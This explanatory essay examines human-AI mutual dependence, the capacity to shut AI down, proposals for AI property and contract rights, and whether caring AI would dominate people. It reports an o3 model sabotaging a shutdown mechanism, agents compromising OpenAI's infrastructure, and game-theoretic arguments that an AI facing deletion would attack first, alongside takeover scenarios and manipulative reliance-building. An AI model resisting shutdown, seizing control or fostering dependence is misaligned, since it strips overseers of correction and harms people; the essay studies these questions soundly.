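At the end of 2026, AI depends on people far more than people depend on it. If everyone who runs power grids, data centres and chip factories stayed at home, AI systems would probably stop within weeks. If AI systems stopped, many people would lose money and time, but farms and hospitals could go back to working much as they did a few years ago. Both kinds of dependence are changing, and people's bargaining position depends on which changes faster.

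One way to measure this mutual dependence is to estimate the share of output that AI production would lose if people stopped cooperating, and the share of their living standard that people would lose if AI stopped. In the bargaining model, the first share determines how much AI gains from human cooperation, and the second determines how badly off people would be without a deal. Both shares depend on how long the interruption lasts, just as a hospital with a generator can manage without the grid for an hour but not for a year.

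### The human work behind AI

AI helps engineers design chips, but people choose what to build and approve the design before a factory starts making it. Inside the factory, machines carry silicon wafers from step to step while technicians repair and adjust the equipment. The most advanced factories rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whose engineers install and service them. This work takes relatively few people, but their skills are rare.

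If those people stopped work, AI would stop growing long before it stopped running. If 5% of the chips in use failed each year and nobody made new ones, about 77% would still work after five years. Losing electricity would stop AI much sooner, because a data centre without power shuts down once its backup fuel runs out. A power station needs only a small crew, but people still have to repair the lines that storms bring down. A strike by grid workers would therefore stop AI quickly, but it would also cut off everyone else unless the workers could disconnect only the data centres.

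Construction still needs many electricians, pipefitters and crane operators, and its pace limits how quickly better software can lead to more AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by requiring that a new system use no more compute than the existing power, cooling and buildings can support. In its example, that supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, so a system that needed twice the available compute would have to wait about 2.8 years unless someone found a way to run it on less.

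There is much less evidence on physical maintenance than on research, but robots seem to do little of it. Most of the millions of industrial robots in factories repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint, in a space people have arranged for them. Finding and replacing a leaking coolant pipe behind a rack of servers is less predictable, so data centres employ technicians. Factory software is also fragmented. According to the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026), AI already improves demand forecasts and reroutes supplies, but connecting these separate systems so that supply chains run autonomously is still a future step.

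AI has taken over much more of the research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the running time of its research agents at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as research output, but an agent can run all day and fail. OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

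| Research task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increases do not measure ability alone.

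METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concludes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, but that METR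 found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Researchers' judgement is proving harder to replace than their coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested AI models on research-related tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

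AI progress would therefore probably slow if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more of either, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think this figure has been rising.

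People also supervise the agents. At OpenAI, they set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If human corrections stopped improving the results, companies would keep supervisors only out of caution or because the law required it.

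Legal permission takes the least labour for people to provide. A few officials can refuse a data centre its building permit or grid connection, and AI systems need people or companies to own property and sign contracts for them. But a refusal, like a property right, matters only if someone enforces it.

People also provide money. Edhan and Hellman point out that workers' savings help finance automation, so rapid automation could cut wages enough to undermine its own funding. Suppose automation needs 30 units of investment a year, of which workers save 10 and the owners of capital and AI save 20. If wages disappeared, investment would fall by a third. They use "breakaway" for the point at which income from capital and AI covers all 30 units. After that, automation could continue even if workers saved nothing.

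### Closing the supply chain

AI would no longer need human labour if AI systems and robots could make and repair everything they depend on, including mines, chip factories and power lines. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she illustrates it by imagining a plague that kills every human, after which self-sufficient AI systems could still maintain themselves and increase in number. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers such systems plausible within five to ten years.

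People might lose their role as experts well before their role as manual workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could first design robots and manage the people who build them. Later, robots could build more robots, factories, power plants and chips, so the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. In the early stage, a technician might repair a generator by following an AI's instructions through a headset. She would still be needed for the repair, but she would be easy to replace because almost anyone could follow the same instructions.

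If 99 of the 100 essential steps in AI production were automated, production would still eventually stop without people to do the last one. But stockpiles could delay the stoppage. If AI's owners had stored a ten-year supply of a part that only people could make, the people who made it would have to strike for more than ten years before production stopped. Stockpiles could therefore weaken people's leverage even before robots could do their work.

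### What happens to unused skills

Some of the best evidence that professionals lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious areas. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

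The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients in the two periods differed, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors would have kept getting worse, or how quickly practice would have restored their skill.

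How people use AI also affects how much skill they lose. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such drop. Airline pilots likewise kept their manual flying skills fairly well but lost more of the mental skills that automation had replaced completely.

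Park and colleagues built a model of how skill and reliance on AI affect each other. Skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI. In each period, skill changes by about

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens only on tasks people still do themselves and is very slow when they have almost no skill. The second part is forgetting. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.05 and people have half of full skill. If they delegate half their tasks, learning and forgetting almost cancel out. If they delegate 90%, skill falls by about 0.02 per period. People also delegate more when AI is better than they are, so losing skill leads them to delegate more and lose still more.

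Because of this feedback, average skill in the simulations falls sharply once AI's ability passes a threshold. Average skill stays above 0.80 when AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale, but drops to 0.59 when AI's ability is 0.85 and to 0.16 when it is 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85, although other assumptions move it between 0.82 and 0.92.

Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis, and very little data supports it. They set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single measurement, which is not enough to tell a sudden collapse from a steady decline. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI. By their calculation from test scores, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023, yet none of the evidence they cite shows a general collapse in professional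 skill.

The warning that recovery could take centuries is also uncertain, because it depends on a value, α, fitted to teenagers' mathematics scores, which are a poor guide to how quickly a country could train electricians. In the paper's equation, if AI disappeared, people with no skill would regain half of it after about 4.6/α periods. If each period is a year, that is about 350 years with the fitted value of 0.013, but about nine years if α were 0.5.

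AI systems might also gain from making people rely on them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser whose messages increase the share of decisions on which a person follows its advice. If each exchange closes a fifth of the gap to complete reliance while 5% of existing reliance fades, the person would end up following the advice on 80% of decisions. An adviser rewarded for approval benefits from building this reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of the paper's examples, the best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 exchanges but not in sessions of 15. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive, but users would lose the convenience of an assistant that remembers them.

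### Switching off all AI for a year

If every AI system shut down tomorrow for a year, programmers would go back to writing code by hand and companies to older ways of forecasting demand. Some shops would run short of goods, and investors in AI companies would lose heavily. The losses would be largest where people use AI most. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher at OpenAI would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep its coding agents. That implies six people with agents produce about as much as ten without them, so a team that lost its agents would lose about 40% of its output. The question was hypothetical and these researchers are unusually heavy users, so most workplaces would probably lose much less. Hospitals and power grids could keep running because many of their staff did the same work before they had AI.

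Suppose no person has done an essential job for 30 years. The last human grid engineers are old and were trained on equipment that no longer exists. Factories have no lights or walkways, because robots need neither. If AI stopped, the grid would fail, water pumps would stop, and city shops would run out of food within days.

People would have to relearn these jobs from almost nothing. Suppose a country needs 100,000 people to run its grid, 1,000 still know how, and each skilled person can train five others a year. The country would have 6,000 skilled workers after one year, 36,000 after two and 216,000 after three. It would have enough during the third year, long after its food had run out. People can survive a shutdown only if they restore enough production to live on before their stores run out.

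People could become unable to credibly threaten to shut down AI even if they were still able to do it. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would be better for the people making it than giving in. Suppose a shutdown would lower people's living standard by 60%. They could credibly threaten a shutdown over a demand that would lower it by 80%, but not over a demand that would lower it by 10%. An AI system or its owners could then make small demands repeatedly. Nine successive cuts of 10% would leave people about 61% worse off, slightly more than a shutdown would, although no single cut would have justified a shutdown. To avoid this, people would have to treat the first demand as the start of a series. As they became more dependent on AI, they could credibly threaten a shutdown over fewer demands, and eventually they perhaps could not do so even to save their lives.

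Military rivalry could make the threat unusable sooner. Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency, when people would be worse than useless at any physical task and every country would depend entirely on an automated military. A country that switched off its own AI would be defenceless against any country that had not. Cotra adds that AI systems could easily take over the world by that stage if they wanted to, so people might not be able to switch them off.

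### Keeping a way out

To keep the option of living without AI, people would need to keep practising essential jobs. In Park and colleagues' simulations with AI's ability set at 0.9, doing a fifth of tasks without AI raises average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Raising average skill above 0.5 requires doing two fifths of tasks without AI. They estimate that one AI-free day a week would reduce that day's output by about 20%, or the week's by 4%. The loss would be much larger if AI did most of the work. If AI made people five times as productive, an AI-free day would reduce that day's output by 80%, or the week's by 16%.

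A trained reserve would be cheaper than making everyone practise. If AI had made a country a hundred times richer, paying 5% of adults today's average income to practise essential jobs would take about 0.05% of its output. Worse service might be harder to accept than the expense, since some patients would have to see a human doctor when AI would treat them better. Simulators could reduce the need to practise on real patients, but probably not remove it. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight.

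Trained people would also need equipment they could operate. A water company could keep hand-operated valves and printed instructions, and a power station could have controls that a human engineer understands. This would mean paying for duplicate equipment and sometimes rejecting a more efficient design because no person could run it. Stores of food and fuel would give people time to take over. About 215 kg of wheat would supply one person's calories for a year and cost roughly $50 at $250 a tonne, excluding storage. Many medicines would expire sooner, and electricity is much harder to store.

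If a country had several independent AI providers, people could shut one down without losing the others. If three providers each supplied a third of the country's needs, any two could replace the third only if the country had built 50% more capacity than it normally used. With five providers, it would need 25% more. Making the providers independent would be harder than building the extra capacity. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be one in a million. A flaw in a chip they all used could make it closer to one in a hundred. Having several providers would also help little if people no longer trusted any AI system.

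In a staged shutdown, people would switch systems off one region or function at a time, starting with the least essential. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and later restored it with restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. In August, further security restrictions cut the computing power allocated to its Astra models by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. Because work moves elsewhere, partial shutdowns can cause little disruption, but they may also do little to slow AI down.

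Regular drills would show what fails without AI. A hospital that worked without AI for one day a year would lose about 0.3% of the year's benefit from it, though such a short drill would miss problems that take a month to appear. Being able to shut down AI in stages would also let people make threats they could carry out without serious harm to themselves. A country that could not survive without AI might still be able to withhold a twentieth of its computing power in response to a small violation, if it had kept enough spare capacity to manage without it.

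## Sharing power through law: property and contract rights for AI systems

People can delete an AI system without its consent because the law treats it as property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this power also endangers people, since a capable system that expects deletion whatever it does has little to lose by attacking first. If it could own property, make contracts and sue, it might gain more from years of trade than from a war. The argument is persuasive for AI that still gains from dealing with people, but Salib and Goldstein accept that it fails otherwise.

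### AI systems as property

Courts would protect an owner's use of an AI system against interference by others. Suppose a customer promises an AI system an hour of computing time in return for designing a bridge. The system cannot sue if the customer fails to deliver, and the owner can take the computing time even if the customer provides it.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for some robots, but the European Union never adopted it. Wyoming and Tennessee have come closest to recognition. *How to Count AIs* describes how both states let organisations register as legal entities even if software carries out their governance. The organisation is the legal person, however, and the software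 has no rights of its own.

Even a company's promises to its own models depend on its goodwill. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that define a trained model), but no model could sue if the company broke that commitment.

### Why each side would attack first

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that have goals people don't share, can predict how people will react, and are roughly as capable as people. Such a system might escape human control, but it might also lose a fight with people. Their model treats people and AI as two players, each of whom can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. In each cell of the table below, the AI's payoff comes first.

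| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

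A company has a reason to attack an AI system, by deleting it, if the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company would gain from the replacement, but everyone would face the danger of retaliation, because the AI would expect governments to side with the company. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting would not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

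The result depends only on how the payoffs rank. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, neither side would want to attack first, and peace could last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model doesn't show that conflict is likely.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

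Many people who worry about the welfare of AI systems would start by protecting them from the worst treatment, such as needless deletion. Salib and Goldstein model a law that would penalize owners for deleting a system but still let them make it work for them all day or give nearly all its computing power to a successor. Under this law, the AI can attack or obey, and people can exploit it or ignore it.

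| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI now does better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000). People do better by exploiting an obedient AI (3,500) than by not exploiting it (3,000). The result is peaceful, but if people stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by attacking them.

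The peace is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to make it obey, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They could get 3,000 by ignoring the AI, so no level of protection would work.

Even where peace is possible given each side's payoffs, the AI might not trust the law. Each protection requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to repeal it later, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger. Promises between any rising power and a declining one are hard to believe for the same reasons.

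### How trade could make peace pay

A contract lets two parties cooperate without caring about each other. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers, and 1 if neither does. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, so the seller won't deliver. If a court makes the buyer compensate the seller, the buyer gets only 2 by cheating, so both keep the bargain.

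A contract between people and AI not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. Ordinary contracts have low enough stakes for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked, then make a similar deal the next week. The AI would need property rights to keep the computing power, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it, since otherwise people could threaten it to get better terms.

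Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But trade can continue, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that often, they face these choices:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

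Trading is now the best response to a partner who trades, but each side still does best to attack an opponent who attacks, so each also needs to believe that the other wants peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could show they want peace by granting rights early, while they could still easily take everything an AI produced, because giving up something valuable would be more convincing than a promise.

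The model makes lasting peace look easier than it would be, partly because it counts a trade in the distant future as fully as a trade today. More trades can make up for discounting the future only if the discount is small, although Salib and Goldstein suggest that they generally would. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To be worth more than 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% per trade. An AI that made 1,000 trades a year and discounted the future by 5% a year would easily meet this condition, but one that saw a 1 in 500 chance of being deleted before each trade would not.

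The other is that an attacker's total is 5,000, however late it attacks. After 10,000 trades, each side has earned 30,000, so an AI that attacked then would lose most of its own earnings. In reality, it might keep them and seize people's earnings as well. If so, a long history of trade would not in itself protect people. The AI would have a reason to keep the peace only while future trade was worth more than what it could take.

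Trade seems to reduce conflict among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is good evidence that a financial stake can change attitudes, but neither group in these studies could replace the other with machines.

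Trade can also fail to protect people whose work is valuable. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and kept the assets it seized, even though this hurt the country's commerce. Similarly, an AI company might profit from breaking a contract with its own system even if people in general would lose, so courts would have to protect AI systems from their makers as well as from other parties.

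### When people have nothing to sell

All of this requires people to have something AI systems want. People could sell land or chips only until they ran out, so in the long run human labour would have to remain valuable. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage for this and, like Noah Smith, accept that it protects people only if AI is short of something people don't need. An AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers if it was short of chips, but if it was short of energy, it would do better to take over the world's power stations and let people starve.

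Salib and Goldstein also accept that, as in Mohseni's model, an AI would have no reason to trade with people if it could easily defeat them and gained nothing from their work. If the first systems considered for rights were already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way," so granting or withholding rights would make no difference.

Rights might even bring that point closer, since an AI could spend its earnings on more chips or on weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would occur without rights too, so at worst rights delay it. They admit that the delay could make the conflict harder for people to win. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to invest in weapons and political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to record how they use computing power.

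Property would make these rules enforceable, because an AI with savings can pay a fine. Ordinary damages, which compensate for harm, would be too small, since an AI that secretly bought chips might not yet have harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the fine on how much the violation helped the AI escape control. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

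The claim that rights at worst delay a conflict assumes that humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. If developers could keep AI under control by other means, granting it property would give a potential rival resources for little benefit. The case for AI rights is therefore strongest if people expect to build systems they can neither align nor reliably control.

### Law that protects people who are not useful

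In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to protect people that doesn't require them to be useful. In a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country for retirement. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want locals who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expects people could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

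On this view, robots would respect a pensioner's house because a legal system that let one robot seize it might also let robots seize each other's property. A legal system can, however, protect some people's property and not others'. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property. AI systems could likewise run their own courts and close them to humans.

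Excluding people would be harder if their property claims were mixed with those of AI systems. Suppose people and AI systems own shares in the same companies, hold each other's debts and register land in the same database. Cancelling every human claim would then disrupt many AI systems' investments too. If people lived on a separate fund that AI systems paid into, cancelling it would disrupt almost nobody else.

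Dwarkesh Patel, co-author of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also wants AI systems to have a stake in existing law, and compares them to taxpayers who support pensioners. He estimates that about a fifth of the income of an American earning six figures goes to older people. Most would not choose to give strangers that much, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. They might leave if the tax were 99%. Patel concludes that AI systems should be able to work, keep a fair part of what they earn and rely on people's promises, so that obeying the law remains their best option.

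He thinks people can offer good terms because they own the chips, factories and money that early AI-run companies will need. A company could build its own car factory in a desert, but it would grow faster by leasing an existing one. Companies that cut themselves off from people would lose out to companies that didn't, provided the rules weren't too burdensome.

The comparison with pensioners is weaker than it looks, because workers have other reasons to support pensioners. Many pensioners are the workers' own parents, who might otherwise need money from their children directly. Workers also expect to grow old, and abolishing pensions would take away their own. AI systems have no human parents and will never become human pensioners. Pensioners can vote against a government that cuts their income, but people would lose that protection too if AI systems controlled elections.

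British pensioners abroad show what can happen when some of these supports weaken. Britain pays its state pension to people who retire to Canada or Australia, but without the annual increases that pensioners at home receive. Until 2024, they also lost the right to vote in British elections after 15 years abroad. The payments have continued, so a legal claim can last without much political support, but inflation has reduced what they buy. Political weakness is only part of the explanation, since Britain does increase pensions for its retirees in the United States, under an agreement between the two governments.

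Patel's comparison is more reassuring about how much supporting people would cost. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a 0.1% tax would pay people as much as the whole economy produces today. Avoiding so small a tax would hardly be worth a legal battle, let alone a war. But an AI system might object more to a claim on land or energy than to a claim on money, and a small tax would protect people only as long as changing the law was more trouble for AI systems than paying the tax.

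### If AI systems owned most of the wealth

If AI systems could keep their earnings, they might eventually own most capital, because they could save more than people do. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments could tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems held them. They also expect AI systems to work harder and innovate more if they can keep some of the proceeds. People might then be better off with half of a fast-growing economy than with all of a slow-growing one.

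How long it would take for AI rights to raise human income depends on how much they increase growth. If they raised growth from 2% to 3% a year but gave AI systems half of all income, it would take about 71 years for the human half to exceed what people would otherwise have had. If they raised growth from 10% to 20%, with the same split, it would take about eight years.

There is little historical evidence for such large gains. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. That is a substantial benefit, but output would need to double to make up for people losing half of it. Serfs also had their own families and fields to work for, whereas developers choose what to train AI systems to pursue. Experiments could test whether an AI system would work harder for pay more directly than Russian history can.

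*How to Count AIs* adds that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Taxing AI systems might also do less harm than taxing people, since people may work less when taxed, while an AI may have no use for leisure. Both points support taxing AI wealth, but voters could tax it only if its owners couldn't block the tax. A ban on AI systems buying political influence might therefore matter more to people's incomes than the initial tax rate.

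### How to count a system that can copy itself

A legal right needs a holder, and an AI system may not have clear boundaries. One program could start 17 copies of itself, hire programs from other companies and shut them all down an hour later. If one of them broke into a neighbour's network, a court would have to decide whom to punish. A similar problem can arise with people. A Brazilian court ordered two identical twins to each pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it.

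*How to Count AIs* argues that the law should group AI systems by their goals. Fining one copy won't deter another that has separate goals, while copies that share a goal could let one accept the blame and the other keep the money. Experiments give some hint that models take their copies into account. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed.

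The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate, and a public register would link the certificate to the human owners. An AI manager could give another system narrow permission, for example to spend up to $100. A careless manager could lose the computing power it needed for its own goals, so managers would have a reason to share control only with systems whose goals matched theirs. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money.

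This is a good way to decide who pays for damage, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what an AI system is. But it gives AI systems much less than Salib and Goldstein's proposal would. The human owner could take all of an A-corp's money as dividends and close it, so an AI manager could not count on keeping anything. The paper suggests that owners of successful A-corps might let the AI managers spend some of the money on the managers' own goals, but that would still be the owner's choice.

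### When the judge is also an AI

Salib and Goldstein assume that judges, police and soldiers will usually enforce the law. That assumption may fail if AI systems take over those jobs. An AI judge might even be a copy of the system it was judging.

*How to Count AIs* argues that if many AI-run companies (A-corps) relied on courts to protect their trade, they would have reasons to act together against one that tried to destroy the legal order. That would help people if the attack also threatened the other A-corps, but it would help less if a court merely began to rule against humans, because the A-corps might lose nothing. Appointing human judges, or AI judges from several unrelated developers, would make bias easier to detect. But someone would still have to enforce the rulings, so people would also need some control over the police.

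### How much power to share

Private-law rights are the smallest step. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, but not take part in making the law. Foreign companies and immigrants already have a similar legal status in many countries. Governments could tax away everything these groups earn but rarely do, because the country would lose the benefits of their business. By granting AI systems these rights, people would gain trading partners they could fine, but would give up the freedom to delete or exploit them at will.

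Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. They oppose a right to unsupervised copying because an AI population could quickly outnumber people. They also oppose broad privacy rights because secrecy could hide AI systems' growing abilities and make both sides misjudge who would win a conflict.

They would grant AI systems private-law rights as soon as the systems could use them to their own benefit. Today's systems can be poor negotiators. One customer reportedly talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. The law often lets children cancel contracts for a similar reason.

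Salib and Goldstein don't think granting rights too early would be very dangerous, because people would unite to withdraw them if AI systems did something frightening. But this weakens their own case, because AI systems would have less reason to rely on rights that people could easily withdraw. If the rights were hard to withdraw, a premature grant would be hard to correct. A constitution might allow withdrawal only after an independent court found that a system had committed a serious offence. That would give law-abiding systems some security while letting people respond to a real threat.

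A further step would give AI systems a say in institutions without giving them control. Large German companies already do something similar for workers, who elect half of the supervisory board, though the shareholders' side can usually break a tie. AI representatives might sit on the body that regulates data centres, where they could object to a rule before it led to conflict. People would keep the deciding vote, but they might stop using it independently. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which politicians come close to promising that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend.

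Political rights would give AI systems the most security, because the systems could vote against a government that threatened their property. People would also give up the most by granting these rights. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots gain legal rights, hold office and become the majority of voters and consumers. Solar panels replace farms because robots can pay more for the land, and most of the remaining people starve. The story is not a forecast, but it shows how people could lose everything through lawful decisions.

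Copying makes equal votes especially risky. In a town with 10,000 human voters, an AI with enough computing power to run 10,001 copies would have a majority. Giving each A-corp one vote would encourage owners to register more of them. Giving AI systems a fixed number of seats would remove the advantage of copying, but even a small number could decide who governs. If AI representatives held ten seats in a parliament of 100, a party with their support would need only 41 of the 90 human seats for a majority. That party's human members might be reluctant to vote to abolish the AI seats.

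## Relying on goodwill: AI systems that care about people

If AI systems no longer benefited from human work or from using the same courts as people, people would have to rely on the systems' goodwill, even if they lived comfortably. Some philosophers think people would then be unfree even if no system ever harmed them. Others think the arrangement could be acceptable if the systems cared about people enough and kept caring. Experiments on current models are partly encouraging, but they don't settle whether developers can build such systems.

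### The kindly master

The Romans regarded a slave as unfree even if his master was kind and let him do whatever he liked. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, bases a general account of freedom on this idea, in which a free person isn't subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent one. Isaiah Berlin had compared freedom to having every door open, even those one doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

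One agent dominates another, in this sense, if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire people for what they say about the government but lets them speak freely at election time. The employees have latitude but lack liberty, because they speak with the employer's permission.

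Power isn't domination if the weaker party can check it. A traffic officer can stop a driver, but the driver can contest the fine and complain about the officer. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can pass it without perfect legal protection, since the prospect of public disgrace may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour. People living on the output of AI systems could pass only if something comparable restrained the systems or their owners.

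Domination can change how people behave even if nobody interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will tend to do what suits the master to avoid interference, so the master controls the slave without having to act. A town that got all its food from an AI system might likewise abandon plans for its own farm for fear that the system would object.

On Berlin's view, only actual interference makes people less free, so an AI that had power over people but left them alone would not reduce their freedom. But even someone who agrees with Berlin would want to know how long the AI would keep treating people well.

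### A master who could never turn unkind

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to superintelligent AI and concludes that people would in effect be its pets. One objection is that developers might build an AI that never stopped caring about people, whereas a kind slaveholder may lose his temper, go bankrupt or die. Sparrow admits that this possibility tests the limits of republican ideas about liberty. He answers that an AI able to harm people if it wanted to would still dominate them, and that they would be free only if its design made it unable ever to want to harm them. He questions whether a machine restricted in this way would be a true agent, and doubts that people could impose the restriction on a superintelligence.

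Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disputes the point about agency. Most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet nobody thinks this stops them being agents. Philosophers also usually treat a perfectly good God as an agent, although such a God could not want anything immoral. These examples are convincing, but they don't address Sparrow's other worry, which is that making an AI's motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. Suppose developers permanently set an AI to protect people's health, and it concluded that nobody should climb mountains or drink wine. It would reliably act on that conclusion, and people would have no way to stop it.

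Luck argues that some domination by a caring AI may be worth having, and doesn't claim that such an AI would leave people free. In one of his examples, a humanity corrupted by luxury decides to attack any alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, superintelligent AI. An AI that could never act against human interests would not prevent this, but one that could override people for the right reasons would. Luck prefers the second AI, and notes that parents rightly have a similar power over their children. But the reader of this example knows that the AI is right, while the people in it would have only the AI's word. Parents' power also has limits, because courts can remove children from bad parents and children grow up.

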